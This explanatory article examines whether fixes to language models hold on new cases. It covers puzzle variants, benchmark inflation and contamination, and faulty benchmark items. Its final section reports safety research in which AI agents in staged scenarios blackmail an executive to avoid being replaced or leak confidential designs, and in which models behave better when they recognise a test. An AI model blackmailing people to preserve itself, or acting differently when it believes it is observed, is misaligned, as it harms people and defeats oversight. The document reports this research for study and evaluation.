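All ten models in the study did worse when the need was removed. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on the ordinary questions but fourth on the average. The human figures are somewhat inflated because the same ratings were used to select the test pairs. The models had to choose one of two options, so these rates may differ from those in free conversation.

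Li and colleagues tested models in July 2026, months after the car wash question had become famous. Most models handled most hidden requirements well, but questions in which an object has to be at the destination were the hardest. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose to drive only 46% of the time on average. The study did not compare any model before and after a patch, so it can't show what OpenAI changed in ChatGPT. It does show that we can't assume a model will answer the tyre question well just because it answers the car wash question well.

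The study also found that one apparent fix failed the paired test. On an earlier set of 500 prompts, the researchers told models to list the conditions necessary for the user's goal before answering. The share of prompts that GPT-5.4 answered correctly all ten times rose from 65.8% to 74.8%. On the 100 pairs, the same instruction barely changed GPT-5.4's accuracy when the need was present, and it made the model choose the demanding action 5 percentage points more often when the need was absent. Only one of the twelve planned prompt-and-model comparisons showed a reliable improvement, and it was small.

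Llama 4 Scout's total score on the 500 prompts was even more misleading. It rose from 51.2% to 57.8%, but accuracy on the questions the instruction was meant to help fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. All of the gain came from questions where the hidden requirement did not apply.

Automatic grading can also introduce errors. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers with known scores. When its grading instructions described the requirement in the original question, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the altered questions as wrong. It made no such mistakes when it received only the question, the correct answer and the response. A developer who uses the same grading instructions for both versions of a question could therefore reject a good patch.

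### Famous puzzles with the difficulty removed

Famous puzzles are useful for variant tests because their solutions are all over the internet. A small edit can make such a puzzle trivial, so a model that fails the easy version probably had the ability to solve it.

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles for *PHANTOM RECALL*. In one standard puzzle, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and each picks a direction at random. They avoid a collision only if all three go the same way round, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, all three ants go clockwise and cannot collide head-on, yet several commercial models still answered 3/4.

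Models solved nearly all of the original puzzles. On the variants, OpenAI's o3 did best, with 59.7% correct, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 with 54.4%. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, got 29.5%. Some of the errors may be due to the answer key. In one puzzle, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain without getting any fur wet, and the expected explanation is that the dog is bald. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues state that they judged answers by whether they matched the key, even if another explanation was plausible.

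Malek and colleagues went further towards identifying the cause. They collected 97 well-known puzzles and wrote a trivial version of each, which they called an "unpuzzle". In one of the originals, whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The question is whether 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons can all end up the same colour. They can't, and proving it takes some mathematics. The unpuzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, and all the chameleons end up maroon.

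Every model did worse on the easy versions. The gap was smallest for o3, which fell 13 percentage points, from 87.6% to 74.2%, and largest for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which fell 62 points. The researchers then rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles with the same logic in a different setting, for example with football fans who change teams instead of chameleons that change colour.

| Model | Original puzzle | Unpuzzle | Unpuzzle in a new setting |
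|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |

All nine models in this comparison did better when the setting was new but the logic was the same, so resemblance to the famous puzzle must explain part of the failure. It doesn't explain all of it, since GPT-4o still failed almost half of the rewritten versions. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the newer ones generally did better. In this smaller set, o3 did no worse on the unpuzzles than on the originals.

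In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) compared models with people on the same questions. They removed the trick from 30 riddles. In one of the original riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

| | Genuine riddles | Riddles without the trick |
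|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The models had looked for a trick in 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles. The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue the text. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to answer the altered version correctly. This is a correlation, but it suggests that if a developer patches a famous failure by training a model until it can recite the example, the model may do worse on a question that only resembles it.

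The averages make the comparison with people look clearer than it is. All nine models ran without their extended reasoning modes, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made far fewer of these errors than the others. The averages also use a more lenient scoring rule than Fascendini and colleagues had announced in advance, because some items turned out to have more than one valid answer, but the pattern was the same under both rules. A question that ends "How is this possible?" normally implies that something needs explaining, so looking for a trick is partly a reasonable response to an odd question.

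None of these puzzle studies tested a patch, but their methods are useful for patching, especially rewriting a puzzle's setting. This can help distinguish a model that lacks the skill from one that fails because the puzzle resembles a familiar text.

### A repair that failed in the finished product

A patch can pass a test on its own and fail once it is part of a larger system. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) used STAR, a scheme from job interviews, to repair the car wash failure in Claude Sonnet 4.5. STAR requires an answer to set out the situation, task, action and result, in that order. The model recommended driving in none of 20 tries without STAR and in 17 of 20 with it.

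How the model described the task seemed to decide the outcome. In all 17 successes, the model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and in the 3 failures it had described it as getting the person there. Extra information helped much less. When the prompt said that the user's car was parked in the driveway at home but did not include STAR, the model succeeded in only 6 of 20 tries.

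In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) then repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With STAR in a ten-line prompt, the model answered correctly in all 20 tries, and in all 100 tries of a later run. Jo also tested the same four steps in the system prompt of InterviewMate, an interview-coaching product, where they appeared among more than 60 lines of other instructions. The model succeeded in 0 of 20 tries with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

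Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics" for pushing the model to answer before working through the steps. One reply recommended walking, then correctly worked out that the car had to be at the car wash. That fits the explanation, but the experiment changed the whole prompt at once, so it can't show which lines caused the failure. A better test would have removed the suspect instructions one at a time.

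Even the success in the short prompt is hard to interpret. The follow-up had no condition without STAR, so Sonnet 4.6 might have answered correctly anyway. Both studies also used a single question whose right answer was always to drive. Neither included a version with a different right answer, such as the gift card one, so they cannot show whether STAR helped the model consider the car or only made it favour driving. Similar instructions that Li and colleagues tried on their pairs brought little or no improvement, which is another reason for caution about STAR.

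### How much a lower score on variants shows

Variant tests can also make models look worse than they are. One of the best-known is GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2025. They took 100 school-level word problems from the public benchmark GSM8K, which models might have seen in training, and made 50 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the variants, and the researchers concluded that language models lack genuine logical reasoning.

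Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. One reason is that the 5,000 variants are not independent. If a problem about fractions is hard for a model, most of its 50 variants will be hard too, so the analysis has to treat them as a group. Another is that there are only 100 originals to compare them with. If a model gets 80% of 100 questions right, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points in either direction.

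The re-evaluation also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to the first study's claim. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder even if the reasoning is the same. When Długosz and colleagues accounted for number size, half of the significant results were no longer significant. For five of the eight affected models, the difference also lost significance with each of four other prompt formats, two of which had the model write a short program to do the calculation.

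If a model gets a sum wrong because the numbers are large, the error still matters to the user. A calculator might fix it, whereas a model that matched the wording of old problems would need a different fix. The re-evaluation is therefore stronger evidence against the claim about reasoning than for the models' reliability. It covered only fairly small, open models, and finding no significant difference doesn't prove that there is none.

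The criticism applies less to the unpuzzles. The edits made those problems easier, so added difficulty cannot explain the lower scores, and the losses of up to 62 points were much larger than the margins of error in GSM-Symbolic. Still, anyone who writes variants has to check whether they are longer, stranger or harder than the originals before attributing lower scores to memorisation.

Traces of memorised text do not prove that a model has failed, either. Malek and colleagues found material from the original puzzle in 76 of GPT-4o's 97 unpuzzle solutions, but 13 of those still reached the right answer. Developers therefore need to check the answers on new cases to find out whether a patch works, even when the accompanying text sounds familiar.

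### Inoculation by fine-tuning

When a model does badly on a set of variants, a developer still has to find out why. Nelson Liu, Roy Schwartz and Noah Smith proposed a method for this in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019). The developer fine-tunes the model on a few of the difficult variants, then on gradually more, and after each step tests it on the original benchmark and on difficult variants it has not seen.

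Suppose a model scores 90% on ordinary questions about refund deadlines and 50% on a set of reworded ones. Fine-tuning the model on a few hundred reworded questions can have three outcomes.

| Reworded questions | Ordinary questions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rise to about 90% | Stay at about 90% | The earlier training data had a gap, and the model could learn from examples that filled it |
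| Stay at about 50% | Stay at about 90% | The model cannot easily learn this from such examples, so the weakness probably lies deeper |
| Rise or stay low | Fall well below 90% | The model has adapted to peculiarities of the new set, or the two sets demand conflicting answers |

Liu, Schwartz and Smith found all three outcomes among tests that had looked like similar evidence that models were brittle. In one group of tests, a model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. A little training stopped irrelevant negative words from confusing the model, but did little to help with spelling errors. Training on numerical problems improved performance on those problems but reduced accuracy on the original benchmark. The models were tiny by today's standards, so these results may not apply to current systems, but the procedure can still be used.

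The first outcome is encouraging, but a shortcut can also produce it. If "drive" is the right answer to every question in the difficult set, a model can close the gap by learning to say "drive". The set should therefore include pairs of questions with opposite answers. The set also needs questions on other subjects if the developer wants to know whether the model has learned something broader. Fascendini and colleagues propose testing whether training on altered riddles would stop models from looking for tricks, and whether any improvement would extend beyond riddles.

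### What a convincing test contains

A test of a patch such as the strawberry repair needs several parts, because each rules out a different explanation for a better score.

1. **A stated cause and scope.** Before testing, the developer writes down what the patch should fix. "The model cannot count letters in single English words" is a claim that a test can refute. "The model is better at spelling" is too vague.
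2. **The old model.** The earlier version answers the same questions with the same settings, and the questions include ones that it used to get right.
3. **Repeated tries.** Ten correct answers in a row are less impressive than they look, since a model that is right only 74% of the time will manage this about once in twenty attempts. For 100 in a row, the corresponding figure is 97%.
4. **New cases with the same cause.** A held-out test covers other words and letters, such as the r's in "cranberry" and the s's in "possession". Publishing them afterwards makes them less useful for later models, which may train on them.
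5. **Cases with a different answer.** "Strawberry" has three r's, and so does "cranberry", so a model that has learned to answer "three" would pass both. The test also needs words with no r's, one or two.
6. **A control patch.** The developer gives another copy of the old model the same amount of training on unrelated material. If that copy improves equally, the examples about letters were not responsible.
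7. **The finished product.** The test runs with the system prompt, tools and settings that users will have, alongside a regression test.
8. **Sound scoring.** People confirm that each question has one right answer, and the analysis treats variants of the same item as a group.

Suppose the old model counts letters correctly in 40% of 500 new words, the control copy in 42%, and the patched model in 96%, with similar accuracy for every letter and every correct count. That would be strong evidence that the patch fixed letter counting in single English words. If the patched model instead scored 100% on "strawberry" and 43% on the new words, the developer would have fixed little more than the example. A score of 96% for r's and 45% for other letters would suggest that the patch fixed counting r's in new words but did little for other letters. The developer would then need to add other letters to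 the training examples and write a new set of test words.

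## Why can a benchmark score rise more than the ability it stands for?

Writing a fresh test for every patch takes time, so developers mostly judge their models by benchmarks that already exist. A benchmark score stands for an ability. A set of 500 bug reports, for example, is supposed to indicate how well a model fixes bugs in general. The score can rise by more than the ability does in four ways:

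- The developer keeps whichever of several versions scores highest.
- The developer trains the model on tasks of the same form as the test.
- The training data contains the test items or their answers.
- Some test items are faulty, so a wrong answer can pass, or a model can pass only by knowing what the test's author expected.

Several of these can affect the same benchmark, and each needs its own check.

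### Keeping the best of many versions

A developer can raise a score by picking the highest-scoring of several versions, even if none is better than the others. Say the engineer at the refund shop trains 20 versions of her patch with slightly different settings. Each has a true accuracy of 70%, which is the share it would get right over an endless supply of such questions. She scores every version on 500 questions.

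A score on 500 questions varies by chance. Its standard error, the typical size of that variation, is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 500) ≈ 0.0205,

or about 2 percentage points. If the versions make their errors independently, the highest of 20 such scores lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value. That gives 70 + 1.87 × 2.05, or about 74%. If the unpatched chatbot also had an accuracy of 70%, the engineer would see a gain of 4 points from a patch that did nothing.

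The table gives the average highest score for other numbers of versions and questions, always with a true accuracy of 70%.

| Versions tried | 100 questions | 500 questions | 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 75% | 72% | 71% |
| 20 | 78% | 74% | 72% |
| 100 | 81% | 75% | 73% |

In practice, 20 versions of one chatbot make many of the same mistakes, which weakens the effect. If the correlation between their scores is 0.75, the inflation halves and the highest score averages about 72%.

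Some versions may also be better than others. If true accuracies vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the errors are again independent, the winner will on average score 75.3% and have a true accuracy of 72.6%. The engineer is right to pick it, but she can't use the winning score as an estimate of its accuracy. To estimate that, she has to score the winner on questions she didn't use to choose it.

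Outsiders can't make this correction unless they know how many versions a developer tried. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated private testing on Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena, a website where people enter a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model. They found that the site let some companies test several models privately and publish only the score they preferred. They counted 27 private models from Meta in March 2025, shortly before the company released Llama 4.

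To measure how much this could help, they entered two identical copies of a model under different names. One copy was rated 1052 and the other 1069. On the site's rating scale, a 17-point lead means winning about 52% of votes against the lower-rated model. This implies a tiny difference in quality, well within the margins of error of roughly 20 points on each rating, but four models from other companies or laboratories still ranked between the two copies. Two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, came out 38 points apart, with nine models between them.

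Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, but this doesn't affect the mathematical point. The two pairs are too few to show how much Meta or anyone else gained. Singh and colleagues recommend that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once.

### Why reusing a test can do less harm than expected

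In the table, going from 20 versions to 100 adds only about one point on a test of 500 questions, so a developer has to try a very large number of versions to gain much from luck alone. Experience with an older benchmark suggests the same.

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used throughout the 2010s to compare object-recognition programs. Hundreds of teams tuned their programs against the same test images. If this had fitted the programs to quirks of those images, much of the decade's progress could have been illusory.

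*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), by Benjamin Recht and colleagues, tested for overfitting caused by reusing the same test images. They collected new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing programs on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the programs stayed largely the same. A program that was one point better on the old images was, on average, slightly more than one point better on the new ones. If reuse had caused overfitting, the latest programs, which had benefited from years of tuning, should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones.

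Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably a little harder. Their procedure relied on how often human labellers agreed that a photo showed a given object, and small changes in that step changed the scores considerably. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the drop to a statistical bias in how the replication had matched the two sets of photos. They estimated that correcting for this bias left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

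This history is good evidence that people can reuse a test for years and still learn which system is better. It is less useful for estimating how often a system will fail, because rankings can stay the same even when accuracy is much lower on new cases. It is also weak evidence about language models whose training data may include the test, because the ImageNet programs mostly learned from a fixed set of training photographs, separate from the test photographs.

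### Training on tasks of the same form

A model can correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia and still lose the point because it writes a paragraph when the test requires the letter "C". Training on thousands of other multiple-choice questions would fix this. The score would rise even though the model had learned no geography and had not been trained on any test items.

Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt named this practice in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). They stress that it isn't cheating. Developers have good reasons to include exercises in pretraining, and a model that follows a required format is more useful. But comparing two models is misleading when only one has been trained this way.

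Researchers tested more than 50 open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models released after November 2023 did better than earlier ones trained with the same amount of computing. When the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same set of relevant exercises before testing it, the older models largely caught up. On two further benchmarks, newer models had no such advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice with lettered answers.

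Giving all the models the same practice before comparing them is also a way to detect the effect. In a follow-up, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), Guanhua Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt did this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. The model rankings from different benchmarks then agreed much more closely. Outsiders can only do this with models they can fine-tune, which rules out many commercial ones.

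Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same total amount of data but varied how much of it came from Chatbot Arena. The model trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, an automatic test made from Arena prompts, while the model trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The added data brought little benefit on other tasks. Companies can also get this kind of training data through private testing, because a company that runs a model on the site can receive the prompts people enter. When the researchers ran three private versions instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

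Whether to call such a gain real depends on what the model is for. The model has improved for users who ask the kinds of questions people ask on the Arena, but a buyer who wants a model for bookkeeping would be wrong to expect the same improvement. The small models fine-tuned on generated calendar questions had the same weakness on a smaller scale, since they did far worse on realistic ones.

### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

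Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025, including a mid-sized one called Maverick. Meta announced that "an experimental chat version" of Maverick had a rating of 1417 on LMArena. That put it in second place, above OpenAI's GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). But the public could not download that version, which Meta's documents described as "optimized for conversationality".

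LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. The site changed its rules and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version wrote longer and more heavily formatted replies, with frequent emoticons. The journalist Kyle Wiggers's *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* reports that when LMArena tested the version of Maverick that people could download, it ranked below three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

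A more serious accusation circulating at the same time was that Meta managers had suggested mixing benchmark test sets into post-training. VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs* traces it to an unverified post on a Chinese-language forum by someone who claimed to work at Meta. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who headed Meta's generative AI group, replied that this was "simply not true and we would never do that". He blamed the uneven quality users noticed on software that still needed adjusting after a fast release. A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants".

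Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* as he was leaving to found his own company that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as adding that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results".

LeCun did not run the group that built Llama 4, and he openly disagreed with the company's direction, so his account is not decisive. It also doesn't contradict Al-Dahle's denial, because a team can pick a different version for each benchmark without training any of them on test items. The public record supports a narrower claim than the rumour did: Meta advertised a rating earned by a version tuned for conversation that its customers could not get. That is still bad for anyone choosing a model.

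### When the answers are in the training data

The remaining two causes of inflated scores, leaked answers and faulty items, both affected the benchmark that the industry relied on most for programming.

SWE-bench takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is a bug report that programmers have already resolved. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix without seeing the tests used to grade it. Some tests check that the bug is gone, and the others are regression tests. In 2024, OpenAI had each of 1,699 problems reviewed by three software engineers, and published 500 that seemed sound as SWE-bench Verified. Model developers then routinely quoted their scores on it when they released models.

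By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published that February, reports an audit that tried to find out why. To test for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to try different ways of getting each model to reveal details that could only have come from training.

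For some items, all three models reproduced either the original programmers' repair or exact details of the problem text. Given only an item's ID, Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the bug report and the repair, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

GPT-5 had access to the correct repairs when it wrote its questions, so the questions could have revealed some of them. OpenAI used a second model to check for this in the strongest cases, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published. The recitations leave little doubt that these models were trained on some of the answers, but they don't show how many points this added to the models' scores, and OpenAI gives no figure.

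Checking whether a model can recite test items misses some contamination, because a model may do better on a problem it has seen without being able to recite it. Developers with access to the training data can search it for the test items. Others can compare the model's scores on problems published before and after its training data ends, or test it on altered versions of the problems. Lower scores on the newer problems suggest contamination, unless those problems are harder.

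### When the test itself is wrong

The other part of the audit covered 138 of the 500 problems, which OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems.

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular way of writing the repair | 35.5% | The tests look for a function named `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions |
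| Tests check for something the problem doesn't ask for | 18.8% | The report describes one bug, but the tests also cover two others that programmers fixed at the same time |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

These faults make good programmers fail, so they should lower scores. A model that solved all the other problems and none of these 82 would score 83.6%, only a little above the best result at the time. But a model that remembers the original repair also remembers the function name that the tests look for. OpenAI first noticed contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its staff considered almost impossible, and it then set up the wider test with GPT-5. For one of the 31, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter might have been added in version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software. Faulty problems like this reward memory, and they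 can decide which model ranks first when the top models have already solved most of the sound problems.

OpenAI concluded that higher scores on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real programming. The evidence is a reason to distrust small gains near 80%, but the audit didn't measure real programming. The 59.4% also doesn't apply to all 500 problems, because OpenAI chose the ones that o3 had trouble with. That choice made it hard to find the opposite fault, tests so lenient that they accept a wrong repair, because o3 would have passed most problems with such tests.

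OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where its check had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

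This time the faults included lenient tests. The engineers named them as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while in the agent review the figure was 4.1%. Faults were adding to the best score. A score of 80.3% means 587 solved tasks, but by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 tasks were sound. The best model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, and by the engineers' count at least 105. It may have satisfied a lenient test with an incomplete repair, guessed an unstated requirement, or known the original repair.

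The faulty tasks can explain only part of the rise in the best score, which was about 417 tasks. Even if all 249 tasks that the engineers rejected had switched from fail to pass, at least 168 of the new successes were on tasks that no one had found to be broken. That is a gain of 23 points, though leaked answers or selection could account for some of it. Models very probably did become better at programming during those eight months, but the published scores exaggerate the improvement or at least leave its size uncertain.

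Human review at this scale is expensive, so researchers look for ways to narrow the search. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) describes a method that uses statistics from educational testing to find questions that unusually many models get wrong. A language model then explains what might be wrong with those questions, and people review the result. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the flagged questions had a demonstrable fault. One answer key accepted "$5" but rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". Correcting one benchmark moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second-highest, a much bigger change in ranking than in the ImageNet replication. The 84% figure doesn't measure how many faulty questions the method missed, and a search that starts from models' failures will tend to overlook questions that are graded too leniently, as the first SWE-bench audit probably did.

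### Errors left behind on "saturated" benchmarks

Faulty items can also hide real failures, which matters more for patching than their effect on model rankings. Developers call a benchmark *saturated* when the best models score around 90% to 95% and stop improving. They usually assume that the remaining errors come from faults in the test and move on to a harder one. Any real failures among those errors then remain unfixed, because developers have little reason to look for them.

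In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on 15 older benchmarks. They gave several leading models a sample of questions from each benchmark and inspected by hand every question that any model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions, such as a problem that starts with ten cattle stalls and later refers to twenty. On the cleaned sets, which they call "platinum benchmarks", a perfect score should be possible and each remaining error should be the model's own. They then counted errors for about two dozen models.

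| Benchmark | Questions sampled | Average errors per model before cleaning | Average errors after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) | 250 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
| SVAMP (short arithmetic problems) | 300 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (longer arithmetic problems) | 300 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| MMLU, high school mathematics | 270 | 20.5 | 19.5 |

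The usual assumption was mostly right for SQuAD2.0 and SVAMP, where cleaning removed more than three quarters of the errors. It was wrong for the other three benchmarks. About half the errors on GSM8K were real, and so were nearly all of those on the Winograd questions and the high school mathematics. A developer could not have told from the scores alone which benchmarks the assumption held for.

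Some of the real failures had a pattern. When a question asked which of two events happened second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time. In a Winograd question, stirring coffee with a pen is a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models answered that "it" was the pen, not the coffee. A developer could group these failures by cause and patch them if anyone were still reading the wrong answers.

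Vendrow and colleagues tested models available in January 2025, and the averages combine strong models with weak ones. Llama 3.3 70B made 44 errors on the cleaned high school mathematics questions, while OpenAI's o1, on its highest reasoning setting, made one. At that setting, o1 had a perfect score on 10 of the 14 text benchmarks. More capable models were generally more reliable, so progress on hard problems had brought progress on easy ones, and today's models would probably make fewer errors. The cleaned sets could still contain wrong answers, because nobody inspected a question if all the models gave the same wrong answer as the key.

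## Do fixes for harmful behaviour hold in situations the tests left out?

Customer complaints can reveal mistakes about refund dates, but developers need to find more harmful behaviour, such as an AI agent blackmailing somebody while handling a company's email, before it happens in real use. They therefore stage such situations with invented people and companies, and train the model if it behaves badly. The best-documented example is Anthropic's work on *agentic misalignment*, its term for an AI agent choosing on its own initiative to do harm to reach a goal.

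### A test that left models no good option

In 2025, Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers the role of Alex, an AI agent that oversees email at a fictional company called Summit Bridge. Alex can read every email and send its own without approval, and its main instruction is to serve American interests. The emails reveal that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is about to replace Alex with a system that has opposite goals, and that he is having an affair.

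The researchers deliberately removed the honest alternatives. The emails implied that employees had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the rest of the leadership could not be reached, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. The researchers also repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. In the final version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 and GPT-4o in 15.

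The test showed that models that normally refuse harmful requests could still choose to do harm under pressure. The figures don't show how often an AI agent would blackmail someone in an ordinary office. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

Adding a rule to the system prompt, the quickest kind of patch, only partly worked. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage lowered its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. In another scenario, where the agent could leak a military contractor's designs to a rival company, a rule against disclosing confidential information lowered the leak rate from 96% to 75%.

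### What the perfect score covers

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the agentic misalignment test, meaning that none of them ever chose blackmail. This is a great improvement on the earlier blackmail rate of 96%, but there are two reasons not to treat the score as a measure of general behaviour.

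Anthropic had trained Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are the only released models to receive this training, so later models' scores must have other causes.

Models can also recognise the test. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, a report on the model's safety testing, withheld full results for three families of scenarios, which involved blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The model had often written that it seemed to be in a test, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to represent what it would do in a real emergency. The system card describes the results as almost perfect, with a handful of bad responses in which the model may have misunderstood the scenario. This is compatible with the later claim of a perfect score on blackmail, since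 the suite also covered other behaviour.

Recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. In the 2025 study, Anthropic ran the blackmail scenario 500 times with an added instruction for Claude Opus 4 to first work out whether the situation was real. The model chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determines its answer, so this result is only suggestive.

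*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%, so some of its perfect score depended on noticing the test. The rate was still far below the 79% that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, had reached in 2025, so most of the improvement seems to have had another cause.

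### Training on actions, reasons, advice and stories

Kutasov and colleagues first investigated where the harmful behaviour came from. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats, with no examples of an agent using tools. The researchers concluded that in unfamiliar situations the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining, including science fiction in which AI systems turn against people. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude.

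The team then tried several kinds of training data, mostly on Sonnet 4. They measured the average rate of harmful actions in three *honeypots*, which are test scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, in this case by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Before the extra training, the rate was 22%. Contamination can't explain the later improvements, because Sonnet 4's pretraining had ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario.

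The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios close to the test, such as one in which an AI system could sabotage a competing system to avoid being shut down. They kept about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, in which the AI had not taken the opportunity. Although every example showed the right behaviour in a very similar situation, training on them only lowered the rate of harmful behaviour from 22% to 15%.

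Adding reasons to the responses worked much better. The researchers generated the new responses with an extra instruction, for example to be open about uncertainty and deeply opposed to deception, and deleted it before training. In one original transcript, an AI that has to assess a boat's damaged propeller takes a sentence or two to reject sabotaging a competing system. In a transcript generated with the extra instruction, an AI explains that changing performance data would be falsification, objects that the performance measure is unfair, and decides to raise this through proper channels. Training on such responses lowered the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% when the researchers used 85 million tokens. The results were similar when they limited every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data doesn't explain why the reasons helped.

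The next dataset was much less like the test. In these conversations, which the researchers call "difficult advice", a person faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice. In one example, the person responsible for a power grid's cybersecurity asks how much of the network automatic defences should be allowed to affect without human approval. Recent attacks have moved faster than the approval process, but an automatic response once cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to pick a number and suggests letting the defences act alone when the effects are small and easy to reverse, and requiring approval for anything that could seriously disrupt service.

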